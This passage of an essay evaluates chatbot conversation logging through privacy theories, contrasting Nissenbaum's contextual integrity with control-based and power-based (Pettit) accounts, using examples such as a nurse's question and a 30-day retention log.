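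A simpler rule would be to treat every conversation as if it came from the most protective setting it plausibly could. For anything beyond an automated scan, the provider would then follow rules like a counselor's. It could still break confidentiality when someone is in serious danger, as counselors may. The rule would bar a contractor from reading the nurse's question to improve the product unless she had agreed.

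### Who shapes the norms

Another objection is that norms often reflect power. If companies log everything for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the theory's presumption will start to favor logging. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may find her picture of norms as a fair compromise naive, since practices may persist because they suit the powerful. She hopes that evaluating interests and values will expose such norms.

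Legal critics point out that people resist abrupt changes but barely notice gradual ones, so a company can change its practices in small steps and have each step judged against the one before. When Anthropic broadened the exception to its 30-day rule, the change was modest and probably few customers noticed. After several more changes like it, an analyst who looked only at current practice might find nothing unusual.

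Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because they represent a settled balance among different interests. A rule that one company wrote three months ago, and that its users accepted by clicking a button, does not represent such a balance, so it should get no presumption in its favor, however many people are now subject to it.

The same reasoning also weakens the argument against archives. If chatbots are too new to have settled norms, opponents of logging can't claim a presumption in their favor either. In the terms of the *Interactive Glossary*, both sides face a gap in the norms and have to argue from interests, values and purposes. The open-ended archive is still unjustified, because nobody can show what it is for. The case for the 30-day log is closer, and depends largely on how much misuse the log catches that a score or summary would miss.

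### Storage that nobody reads

Nissenbaum (2007) presented contextual integrity as a framework for evaluating transfers of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy. An archive that nobody opens may seem to involve no transfer beyond the original one. If the nurse's question sits on a server for ten years and is then deleted unread, it is hard to name a recipient who should not have had it.

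Part of the reply is that the nurse may have sent her question on the condition that the provider delete it after answering, just as a patient may speak on the condition that the doctor keep quiet. A provider that keeps the question for ten years has broken that condition even if nobody looks at it. The theory can therefore account for time without a new feature, but only if deletion was part of the understanding.

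Stored text can also reach new recipients without another decision by the user. Nissenbaum considered a sixth feature because a company can obtain data by buying the business that holds it, even where a transfer between the two would have broken the rules. A court order can have the same effect, as when OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the publishers. An analyst can count these risks when weighing people's interests, but the theory describes the danger of an unread archive only indirectly, through flows that may never happen.

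### Two rival accounts

The most familiar alternative defines privacy as, in the legal scholar Charles Fried's words, "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted in Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). On this view, the main question about any log is whether the user agreed to it. This makes some cases easy to judge. When a court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, those users lost control of them, and we can see this without identifying a setting or weighing values.

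Control also fits Tran and colleagues' findings, since asking people in advance was one of the few things that improved their ratings. But it protects the nurse poorly if she clicked "I agree" to terms that let contractors read her chats, and it does nothing for the patient, who never agreed. In an article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Nissenbaum argued that websites need substantive limits on what they collect, with whom they share it and under what conditions. Consent is one possible condition in her theory, but it doesn't make every flow of information acceptable.

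The other rival view is about power. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Applied to privacy, this means that keeping an archive wrongs people as soon as it puts them at the mercy of whoever can open it. Storing the nurse's question is then a problem from the first day, even if nobody reads it, because a company she can't hold to account could use it against her.

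This account deals with unread storage better than Nissenbaum's, and it raises different questions about a design: who could open the text, who could stop them, and whether the user would find out. Keys that the provider doesn't hold, an outside auditor and a judge's approval would each reduce the provider's power, but a promise not to look would not, because the provider could withdraw it. The account also explains what is troubling about an alert that goes to the nurse's employer, who has more power over her than any AI company does.

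Taken alone, however, the account from power would rule out too much. The hospital already holds the nurse's personnel file and her patients' records, and few people think it should stop keeping either. The test should be whether someone outside the hospital can check how it uses them, and a 30-day log with real outside checks could pass that test. Criminals also exercise power over people. A rental fraudster who takes a family's deposit interferes in their lives at will, and a provider that refuses to look for such people leaves the family exposed to that power.
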